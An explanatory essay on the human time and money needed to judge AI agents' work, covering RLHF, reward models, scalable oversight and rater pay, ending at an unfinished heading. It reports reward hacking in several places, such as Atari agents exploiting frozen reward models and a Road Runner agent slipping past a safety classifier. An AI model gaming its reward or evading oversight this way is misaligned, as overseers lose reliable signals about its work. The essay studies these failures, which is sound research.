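# Human feedback as a scarce resource: what it costs to judge the work of AI agents, and how that limits the value of automation

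## Where people's judgement is needed in training and using agents

An AI agent completes a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web, running calculations and writing up the result, without a person directing each step. During training, people rate the agent's behaviour so that it learns what they want. Once the agent is at work, somebody has to check its output before relying on it. Experts' time does not get cheaper as computing does, so the human share of the cost tends to grow as agents become cheaper to run.

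A research firm might want an agent to write market reports, each a few pages on the price and supply of some commodity. To train the agent, the developer has it write many drafts and pays people who know the trade to read them. These raters compare two drafts on the same question and pick the better one, or give a single draft a mark out of ten. Each such evaluation is a judgement, and human feedback means the ratings, comparisons and corrections from which the agent learns. Once the agent is in use, an analyst at the firm has to check whether the prices in each report match their sources and whether the forecast follows from them, because a client may rely on the report when signing a contract. The time this takes is called checking time, and it reduces the time the agent saves.

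Checking an agent's work is in tension with the reason for using one. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) observes that designers cannot monitor every action of an AI system, partly because it acts too fast and partly because people often automate a task so that it can run without constant oversight.

### Agents, rewards and the missing score

Reinforcement learning is the standard framework for training an agent by trial and error. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that acts in an environment over a sequence of steps. At each step it takes an action, such as a keystroke or a motor movement, and receives an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. The agent's policy assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid h_t)$ to each possible next action $a$, given the history $h_t$ of its past actions and observations. Training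 adjusts the policy to raise the average reward or the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

For the agent that writes market reports, the actions are searches and sentences, and the observations are the pages it finds. The reward should be a score for the finished report's quality, but it is hard to say where that score would come from.

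Games have a built-in measure of success, such as the score in an Atari game or the winner of a board game. Leike and colleagues point out that ordering food, answering email and running a business have no built-in score, so the objective can come only from the intentions of the person who wants the work done. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that even a clear sign of success may come too rarely for an agent to learn from it. For example, a client's contract might pay off a year after the report. Designers then reward intermediate signs of progress, but an agent can collect those rewards without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer who rewarded the number of sources in a market report would probably get a report padded with citations. In machine translation, systems that directly optimise BLEU,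 a widely used automatic score for accuracy, produce degenerate translations.

Alternatively, people can supply the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people define the objective and refine it during training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning fixes it in advance. Usually a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict people's judgements and scores the agent's work, so training does not have to wait for a person at every step. RLHF also requires less skill from people than demonstration does, since a rater can recognise a good market report without being able to write one.

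### Why people cannot give feedback once and reuse it

Training image classifiers takes less human effort than training agents, because people label a set of photographs once and any number of models can learn from the same labels. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an essay probably written in 2015, is an early account of why agents are different. It is part of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, a series in which Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, speculated about how to design AI systems that are both safe and efficient.

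Christiano gives the example of a system that answers questions. Developers could train it to reproduce answers that people have written to a large stock of questions, and other developers could reuse the whole database. A system trained this way learns to imitate people rather than to answer well, because it gets no credit for any answer unlike the human one. For instance, it will not learn to admit that it doesn't know a common-sense fact, or to use stiff, formulaic wording where that is the clearest it can manage. It also ends up in conversations that the database does not cover, because users respond to its particular mistakes with things people seldom say to each other.

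Suppose instead that the system answers and a person scores the answer. Any answer that works now gets credit, but the scores apply only to the answers this system happened to give. A different system would give different answers, and so will the same system later in its training. The problem is worse for an agent in a complex environment, because its actions shape the situations it meets next. With the market reports, early drafts might get prices wrong, and the raters' judgements would teach the agent to copy prices correctly. Later drafts would have the right prices but contain a bad inference. Raters have to keep reading new drafts for as long as the agent keeps changing, because their old judgements contain almost nothing about these later errors.

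The Arbital essay proposes three ways to use less human time. Developers can train an evaluator to predict people's ratings and, in parallel, train the agent on those predictions. Christiano saw an advantage in having this evaluator compare answers, because comparisons still make sense as the answers improve, while absolute scores need constant adjustment. Developers can also ask people only about the cases most likely to be informative (active learning). Finally, they can combine the feedback with other data, labelled or not, which is usually far more plentiful.

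In *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, an interview by Kumar (2016), Christiano said that a good evaluation could mean spending several hours on a decision the machine made in one second. His remedy was again to choose which decisions people evaluate. For example, if a phone interrupts a call with a calendar alert, and has never done anything like that before, that decision should go to a person.

In recent work, training still needed fresh feedback. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories of about 1,000 words. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgements. When the small model graded its own stories, the expert's scores rose at first but fell within a few hundred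 training steps, and this method captured only 8% of the improvement from direct training. Updating the grader at intervals with the expert's written comments on new stories captured about 80% of that improvement with as little as a twentieth of the expert judgements used in direct training, and all of it with a third.

If a human expert took ten minutes to judge each story, 100,000 judgements would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work. A twentieth as many would take five months, which is a large saving but still a lot of a specialist's time for one skill in one small model. The expert in the experiment was itself a model, so the experiment counted samples but did not measure how quickly or consistently a person would have supplied them.

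### Scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) called the problem scalable oversight, the name most later work uses. The paper discusses accidents that happen when a designer knows the right objective, or could find it out by asking someone, but it is impractical to ask often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. The robot could usefully ask people in the office whether they have lost anything, but it cannot do so for every object on the floor.

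The designer of an office-cleaning robot cares about something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user looks happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. A robot can pass both by sweeping the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested a formal version of the problem, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, or episodes, but the designer evaluates it on all of them. The agent can learn from only the scored episodes, but this is generally very slow. The challenge is to learn nearly as fast as if every episode had a score.

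Christiano gives a simple way to combine the two kinds of signal in another essay, Arbital's *ai control on cheap*. Let $R$ be the cheap signal and $A$ a person's careful judgement. The agent receives $R$ on every episode. On a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes a person also judges the work, and the agent receives an extra reward of $(A-R)/\varepsilon$. The expected reward is then

$$R + \varepsilon \cdot \frac{A-R}{\varepsilon} = A,$$

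so on average the agent trains on the careful judgement even though people looked at only a fraction of the episodes. The price is noise. For given values of $A$ and $R$, the standard deviation of the reward is $|A-R|\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$, which is about ten times the gap between the two signals when people judge 1% of episodes. Judging so rarely is therefore practical only if the cheap signal is already close to right. An automatic check that the figures in a market report match their sources might be close enough to let raters read very few drafts. A count of the pages would not.

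The term's emphasis has since shifted from how much there is to judge to how hard it is to judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) contrasts the 2016 usage, which was about making good use of limited human oversight, with a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, which is about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The same paper reports finding no literature on how people could maintain oversight when AI systems produce work in bulk, as they do when automating AI research. That claim seems too strong for training, where Ye and Benton address the case in which people could judge each output but there are too many of them. It is more plausible for checking finished work.

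### Whether judging is easier than doing

Leike and colleagues want training an aligned agent, meaning one that behaves as its user intends, to involve no penalty in cost or performance compared with other ways of training. Otherwise developers have a reason to build unaligned agents. Christiano sets a looser threshold in the Arbital essay on cheap control, where he guesses that society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more, or perhaps even twice as much. He would still aim for no extra cost, because inefficiencies that look minor on paper often make a design impractical.

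Leike and colleagues considered it an open question whether developers can collect enough feedback to meet the standard. A large enough reward model would learn the correct reward from unlimited data of the right kind, but with a realistic budget, success depends on how well the model generalises from the judgements it has. They were hopeful because an agent that has learned to do many real tasks may already have picked up concepts such as cooperation and fairness, in which case people need far fewer judgements to convey what they want. They also worried that an agent that does not generalise as humans do may solve a task in an unexpected and unwelcome way, and that more labels alone may not fix this.

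Their approach also explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, in that it takes less labour or fewer insights. In computer science, for example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Research papers are a looser example, since peer reviewers routinely assess work that took far longer to produce than to review.

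The assumption that judging an outcome is easier than producing it fails for questions with very few possible answers. If an agent reports only that aluminium prices will rise next quarter, an analyst has to redo the forecast to check it. Leike and colleagues reply that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because evaluating an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one. People also need help to judge some outcomes well, such as machine code, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects come late. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike argued that AI progress makes harder tasks possible but does not raise the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate.

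Even where judging a piece of work is easier than producing it, training an agent requires judging a great many pieces. Leike and colleagues discuss an agent that writes fantasy novels, where a rater would have to read the whole book to score it. If a novel takes 2,000 hours to write and ten to read, judging one is 200 times faster than writing one. But reading 1,000 drafts would take 10,000 hours, which is enough time to write five novels by hand.

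### The cost of judgement as a product

Human cost is therefore the product of two quantities:

$$\text{human cost} = \text{number of judgements} \times \text{time per judgement}$$

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the problem of scalable oversight to much the same two difficulties. Having people evaluate a system frequently is expensive, and the behaviour they have to evaluate is complex.

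The formula applies to both training and use, but the number of judgements grows with the agent's output only in use. Suppose that reading one market report properly takes 20 minutes. If training needs 5,000 judgements, the raters spend about 1,670 hours, and the firm can spread those hours over every report the agent writes, at least until it retrains the agent. If the agent then writes 100 reports a week and an analyst reads them all, checking takes about 33 hours a week. After 50 weeks the analyst has spent as long on checking as the raters spent on training, and doubling the agent's output would double the weekly hours.

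## What it costs to have people judge an agent's work

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, measured the number of human judgements and the time each one took while training agents to play three Atari games. They wanted an agent to learn without ever taking a catastrophic action, meaning one that the human overseer would not accept under any circumstances. Standard reinforcement learning cannot do this, because an agent learns to avoid an action only by trying it, or something like it, and getting a bad reward. So a person watched every frame and, when the agent was about to take a catastrophic action, blocked it, substituted a safe one and penalised the agent.

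Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as one. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting the barriers that protect the player; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level.

Two of the researchers watched the agent play for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. They made one judgement per frame, either blocking the agent's proposed action or letting it through. The team then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to predict these decisions, and it took over from the human for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. They tuned the Blocker to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even though this meant blocking some harmless actions.

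### Results in the three games

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Most feedback on an agent's work goes out of date as the agent changes, but these judgements remained valid, probably because they concerned only whether a paddle was near the bottom of the screen, which does not depend on which agent is moving it.

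The results were worse in Road Runner. An agent can earn more points in this game by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level, which is easier for it than the second. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the others in the training data, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

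The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. Retraining on the corrected labels cut deaths from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The rate without oversight was 0.005, so the improved Blocker prevented about 98% of deaths, though the experiment was aiming for zero deaths.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether an agent could do without the Blocker once it had learned what to avoid. They stopped blocking one group of agents but gave them a large penalty for each catastrophe. These agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate in all three games. In Pong the reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it continues to learn. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent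 stopped attempting catastrophic actions completely only when the researchers turned off learning and made it always take its top-rated action. An agent that is still learning therefore needs constant oversight, which a person could not have provided for the tens of millions of frames that training takes.

### Why rare failures cost more to learn from

The human time in this scheme is the time it takes to collect enough examples to train the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues write it as

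$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to see, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person goes through for each catastrophe among them. In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds, the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes, and one turned up every 166 observations:

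$$0.8\ \text{s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900\ \text{s} \approx 4.4\ \text{hours}.$$

The figure of 120 is small because the forbidden zone is such a simple concept. The figure of 166 is small because a beginner blunders into the zone all the time. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, after about 200,000 frames, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Had the researchers started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

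$$0.8\ \text{s} \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9.6\ \text{million s} \approx 110\ \text{days}.$$

That is 110 days of nonstop work, or about 15 months of office hours, and the Blocker would have learned the same rule.

Finding a failure takes longer as failures become rarer, because a person has to look at the safe cases to find the unsafe ones. If a fraction $q$ of an agent's outputs contain a given kind of failure, a rater goes through $1/q$ outputs on average to find one. If judging each output takes time $t$, finding one example takes $t/q$ on average. At 20 minutes per market report, finding a flawed one takes an average of 100 minutes when one report in five has a serious mistake. When one in 500 does, it takes about 167 hours, or a month of an analyst's work.

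The difficulty of collecting examples of rare failures matters less than it seems for ordinary mistakes, because an agent that rarely makes them also does less harm, and at some point the developer can reasonably stop looking for more. It is a serious problem for failures that are unacceptable even once. Saunders and colleagues also point out that agents that learn faster can require more human time, because they spend less time in the early phase when failures are frequent and easy to collect.

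Failures can also be rare because the agent takes a long time to reach the places where they happen. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, the player dies by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that overseeing it would take a person at least a year. If anything, that is too low. At the Pong experiment's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about 22,000 hours, or over ten years of full-time work. Even at a tenth of a second per frame, which they treat as the limit of human speed, it would take 2,800 hours.

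One remedy is to make failures common while a person is watching. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Look Before You Leap* with simulated robots that had to reach a target or run forward without touching an obstacle. During human oversight, they hid the penalty for collisions from the agent so that it did not learn to avoid them, and they sometimes started it right beside the obstacle. Oversight took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged robot. They report that each label took a tenth of a second, so three hours is enough for roughly 100,000 labels.

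Both tricks work only when the developer can choose where the agent starts and collisions do no harm, so they suit simulators better than a live business. The developer also has to know roughly where the danger lies. Starting a robot next to an obstacle produces many collisions, but it would not have revealed the Road Runner agent's strategy of waiting in the corner.

Saunders and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having people explain what makes an action catastrophic as well as blocking it. An explanation takes longer than a yes or no, but the Blocker might then need fewer examples.

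### How long one judgement takes

The judgements in Pong took under a second partly because the researchers chose catastrophes that a person with no skill at the game could see coming and prevent at the last moment. Losing a point would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle. To block that mistake, the person would have to play well and think ahead.

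Xu and colleagues got round this problem by having a machine look ahead. People labelled only the obstacle itself as unsafe, which takes no foresight. The system then used a learned model of its surroundings to predict where the agent's next several steps would lead, and intervened if the predicted path ended in an obstacle. This works for a robot whose movements are easy to predict, but there is no comparable model of how a client will react to a market report.

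Many mistakes in office work, like those that lose a point in Pong, show up only later. An agent may misread the scope of a question in its first few searches, and the damage appears only in the forecast on the last page. Raters don't have to find the source of such an error if they judge only the finished report. Leike and colleagues explain that the learning algorithm then has to work out which actions earned the score, a problem known as credit assignment. The rater makes one judgement per report instead of the several hundred that judging every step might require, but it takes longer than judging a single step because the rater has to read the whole report.

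Some outcomes take much longer to judge than others. Leike and colleagues list several causes, which affect the cost in different ways. Technical work, such as machine code, needs specialist raters, who cost more per hour. Highly complex outcomes, such as a corporate network or a folded protein, take many hours to judge because so many parts interact. The internal activations of a neural network are even more complex, with far more numbers than anyone could read.

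Adding raters does not help when the effects of an agent's work are delayed. If a report forecasts aluminium prices for the next quarter, nobody can know for three months whether the forecast was right. A developer who cannot wait has to ask raters whether the reasoning looks sound, and a fluent but mistaken report can pass that test. Raters may also have no reliable way to judge unfamiliar outcomes, however long they look.

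Leike and colleagues' example of a novel-writing agent shows that work can be slow to judge even when it isn't technical. A rater who reads only one chapter to save time can judge the prose, but not whether the plot is coherent or the ending follows from what came before. An agent trained only on ratings of single chapters isn't rewarded for getting these right.

Judging times vary so widely that they largely determine which kinds of feedback a developer can afford. In early experiments with reward models, a person compared two video clips lasting a second or two. At four seconds per comparison, 10,000 judgements take about 11 hours. For expert work, suppose judging takes 27% as long as an expert needs to do the task, a figure from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark of professional tasks. An eight-hour task then takes 2.16 hours to judge, and 10,000 judgements take 21,600 hours, more than ten years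 of full-time work. At $100 an hour, they cost about $2.2 million.

The table gives the cost of 10,000 judgements at three hourly rates, with the 20-minute market report in between.

| What the rater judges | Time per judgement | Hours for 10,000 | At $20 an hour | At $100 an hour | At $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short video clips | 4 seconds | 11 | $220 | $1,100 | $4,400 |
| A market report | 20 minutes | 3,300 | $67,000 | $330,000 | $1.3 million |
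| An eight-hour expert task | 2.16 hours | 21,600 | $430,000 | $2.2 million | $8.6 million |

Using the most expensive raters instead of the cheapest multiplies the cost of judging by 20, and judging expert tasks instead of video clips multiplies it by more than 1,900. These increases tend to occur together, because the work that takes longest to judge is often work that only well-paid people can judge.

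Having a person oversee the agent also limits how fast it can go. Saunders and colleagues note that a person can block actions only if events move slowly enough to follow, which rules out tasks that are fast by nature. Developers can usually slow down tasks that run on a computer, as the researchers did with the games, but training may then take too long to be useful.

### What raters earn

The rates in the table are within the range companies now advertise. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physics specialists and up to $120 for software engineers.

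Most offers are lower. *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the job board AITraining.jobs, covers 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Among roles open to US residents, the median for mathematics and science was $90 an hour. Medians varied widely by platform, from $18 to $180 for finance and accounting, from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing, and from $30 to $110 for software.

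Some of this spread arises because platforms hire in different countries, but even among roles open to US residents, the medians for law, medicine and finance together run from $24 to $300. Platforms may also use one label for quite different work, since a "finance" role could mean checking sums or assessing a merger. These are advertised rates, and the job board does not record how many hours anybody worked at them. The developer will also pay more than the rater earns, because the platform takes a share.

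People paid to produce feedback spend much of their time on work other than comparing finished outputs. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese-language report, describes contractors at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then wrote an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of criteria for what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

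AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write such lists, according to the same report, because financial analyses and advertisements have no objective test like the one for whether code runs. A rater who reads drafts has to read more of them whenever the agent produces more. A list of criteria takes several hours to write, but it can then be used to judge every answer to the same question, provided that something cheaper than an expert can apply it.

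### Spending on human data compared with computing

Outside estimates of total spending are rough. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 report in The Verge, found no good statistics, but it gives estimates from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion for the year, the vast majority of it from about five companies. At $100 an hour, $10 billion would buy 100 million hours of expert time, or a year of full-time work from about 48,000 people. The true number of hours could be higher, since many raters earn less than $100 an hour, or lower, since the suppliers keep part of the money.

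Suppliers' revenue has grown quickly. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, reached nearly $1 billion in gross annualised revenue from AI training, up from $550 million. Annualised revenue projects revenue from a recent period over a full year, so it is higher than what the company has collected.

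How this cost compares with the cost of computing depends a lot on what one counts. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, compares the combined estimated 2024 revenues of the main data-labelling companies with the computing cost of training six leading models released that year. It estimates that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing. It also estimates that labelling costs had grown 88-fold since 2023, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. Zhu and Kang attribute much of the growth in labelling costs to a single company that started from almost nothing, and they do not expect that growth to continue.

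The 3.1 ratio probably overstates the human share. The numerator is the suppliers' revenue from all their customers, while the denominator covers only the final training runs of six models, leaving out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres. A developer that runs many experiments for each model it releases could easily spend more on computing than on human data. The ratio is more useful for deciding whether to extend a particular training run, because by then the experiments are already paid for.

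Zhu and Kang also compare the costs of annotation and computing for two models. SkyRL-SQL, which turns ordinary questions into database queries, was trained with $360 of computing and 600 annotated examples. They estimate that the examples cost about $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. MiniMax-M1, a larger reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing for its reinforcement learning and about 140,000 examples. At $100 each, the examples would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing.

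These comparisons depend on the assumed price of $100 per example. The examples cost more than the computing if each costs over 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL, or over $3.60 for MiniMax-M1. Any example that takes an expert more than a few minutes costs more than either amount. But the MiniMax calculation estimates what the examples would have cost if people had labelled them. Labelling that many by hand would have been by far the largest expense, which gives developers a good reason to take examples from existing sources or generate them with another model, as they often can.

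Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, made a similar calculation for the much larger body of text from which a language model first learns. For 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, they estimated the cost of paying people to write that text from scratch. Even at low wages, it would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. They used the estimate to argue that the people who wrote the text deserve payment, and it covers writing rather than judging. But it helps explain why developers get most of a model's knowledge from text they did not commission, and pay for human time only in the last stages of training, where the agent cannot learn what its users want from existing text.

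### Disagreement between raters

An output often needs more than one judgement, because raters make mistakes and disagree. Saunders and Sastry mislabelled some frames of the game Road Runner, even though they had designed the experiment and only had to judge whether the bird was about to die. People are also inconsistent over time. Leike and colleagues note that people generally do poorly at training agents with numerical rewards, partly because the rewards they give depend on how the agent is currently behaving.

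A developer can reduce mistakes by asking several people and taking the majority view. Suppose that each rater picks the better of two reports with probability $p = 0.8$, and that raters err independently. Two raters then agree on only 68% of pairs, since they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. The majority of three raters is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.896,$$

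so tripling the cost cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%. Five raters bring it down to about 6%. The gains come more slowly after that, and independence is a charitable assumption. If a report contains an error that sounds plausible to anyone in the trade, all five raters may miss it together.

Repeated judgements are not always the best use of money. A reward model that learns from thousands of comparisons averages out many independent mistakes, so for training it may be better to use the extra judgements on new reports. Repeats are more useful when the developer has few examples of what matters. The Pong data contained only 120 catastrophes, so a dozen wrong labels would have been a tenth of the evidence. Errors that an agent can exploit are worse than random noise, because training pushes the agent towards them. That may be why 20 minutes of corrections made such a difference in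 Road Runner after four and a half hours of labelling.

Some disagreements between raters reflect different preferences rather than mistakes. One analyst may want a cautious forecast with a wide range, and another a single number that a client can act on. Asking more analysts shows how opinion divides, but someone still has to decide which kind of report the agent should write. The usual solution is to give raters written guidelines, which make their judgements more consistent but take more expert time to write and to revise when new cases come up.

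The extra judgements multiply the other costs. Suppose one market report in 50 contains a serious mistake, and the developer wants 200 flawed reports to learn from. Three raters each spend 20 minutes on every report, at $100 an hour. They must read 10,000 reports, which takes 10,000 hours in total and costs $1 million. If the agent then improves to one serious mistake in 500 reports, the next 200 examples cost $10 million.

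## Reward models that learn to predict people's judgements

If a reward model scores the agent's work, people only need to provide enough judgements to train the reward model, which can be far fewer than the agent needs.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made it practical to train agents built on large neural networks with human feedback. Such agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so people could train them only if the amount of feedback fell by several orders of magnitude.

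### How an agent learns from predicted judgements

Their system repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays a game or controls a simulated robot. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person.
3. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equally good, or says that no comparison is possible, in which case the system discards the pair.
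4. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and the agent carries on with the updated predictions.

These steps run in parallel. While a rater looks at one pair, the agent goes on playing and learning from the current predictions.

The researchers asked people to compare clips because their comparisons were more consistent than their numerical scores. On the robot tasks, reward models also learned much better from comparisons than from each clip's true total score, probably because the scores varied so widely. In the Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

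Longer clips were more useful than short ones, but less useful per frame. Very short clips saved little time because raters needed a moment to work out what was happening. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips for which judging time rose in proportion to length. Some earlier systems had asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. By using clips instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

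### Turning choices into scores

A comparison shows which clip a person prefers but not by how much, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the two. Let $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ be the predicted reward for one step, given the agent's observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, and let $R(\sigma)$ be the sum of these rewards over a clip $\sigma$. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

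$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}}.$$

Only the difference between the two totals matters, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1, and let $\mu$ record the actual answer: 1 for clip 1, 0 for clip 2 and one half for a tie. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

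$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( \mu \log p + (1-\mu) \log (1-p) \right),$$

where the sum runs over all the compared pairs.

Suppose the reward model gives clip 1 a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1. The predicted probability that a rater picks clip 1 is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 0.73$. If the rater picks clip 1, this pair adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss, and training widens the gap between the totals a little. If the rater picks clip 2, the pair adds 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient 2.7 times as large. After thousands of such adjustments, steps that tend to appear in preferred clips have high scores.

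Raters sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the answer is random. The predicted probability that a rater will choose a given clip then never exceeds 95%, so a single mistake has less influence on the scores.

A reward model that gives each output a single number cannot represent circular preferences. Three analysts could easily produce these by majority vote. Two might prefer a cautious market report to a bold one, two a bold report to a detailed one, and two a detailed report to a cautious one. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) consider a single score the wrong form for judging open-ended work, and train on a richer model of preference that allows such cycles.

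### Results with robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward from their agents and used it only to measure how well the agents had learned. People answered 700 comparison queries for each of eight simulated robot tasks, and the agents nearly matched others trained on the true reward. People answered 5,500 queries for each of seven Atari games, where the results were more mixed.

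Most raters were contractors given only a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per query on average, and each experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. At that rate, 5,500 queries would take 4.6 to 7.6 hours, so the Atari raters must have averaged close to three seconds. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the games and simulators.

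To separate the limits of the method from human error, the researchers also trained agents with a simulated rater, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. In Pong and BeamRider, agents trained on 3,300 of its judgements matched or nearly matched agents trained on the game score. In Seaquest and Qbert, they got close but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never caught up. Human raters did about as well as the program or slightly worse, and training on 5,500 of their judgements often gave about the same results as training on 3,300 of the program's.

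With real raters, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent learned better from people's judgements than from the game score. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but the raters preferred any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from.

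The method also worked for goals that had no score. The researchers used 900 queries, which took less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari experiment cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of judgements further would bring diminishing returns. That was true for work that anyone could judge in a few seconds. If each of the experiment's 5,500 judgements took 20 minutes, as reading a market report might, they would take about 1,830 hours in total and cost $183,000 at $100 an hour.

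### Scoring behaviour that nobody rated

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the method to nine games, some much harder to explore. Their agents first imitated an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, which in most experiments came from a simulated rater. Adding the expert's demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

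An agent in these experiments trained for 50 million steps. A clip of 25 steps lasted about 1.7 seconds, so watching all of the agent's play would take about 940 hours. Comparing 6,800 pairs of clips at four seconds each takes under eight hours. Those clips cover about 0.7% of the play, and the reward model scored the rest without any human judgement.

The saving therefore depends on how well the reward model generalises to behaviour that nobody rated. A reward model that is accurate on average can still fail, because training moves the agent towards whatever the model scores highly, including work it overrates. Suppose it wrongly gives top marks to one market report in 1,000. A developer who tests it on 100 random reports has a 90% chance of seeing no such error. But if the agent writes 1,000 drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that at least one draft has undeserved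 top marks, and the agent will probably keep that draft.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of what mattered, because the agent later reached situations unlike those in the early clips. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

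Ibarz and colleagues tested the problem more directly by freezing reward models from successful training runs and using them to train new agents from scratch. Although these reward models were already trained, the new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning alongside them. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

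While the reward model was still learning, this kind of reward hacking did not last. Once an agent used a trick often enough, the trick appeared in the clips, the rater marked it down, and the next version of the reward model gave it a lower score. Performance still dropped temporarily in some runs, especially when the labels contained errors.

Real raters tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The agents then got stuck repeating those movements, because this earned more predicted reward than making progress.

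### Measuring over-optimisation

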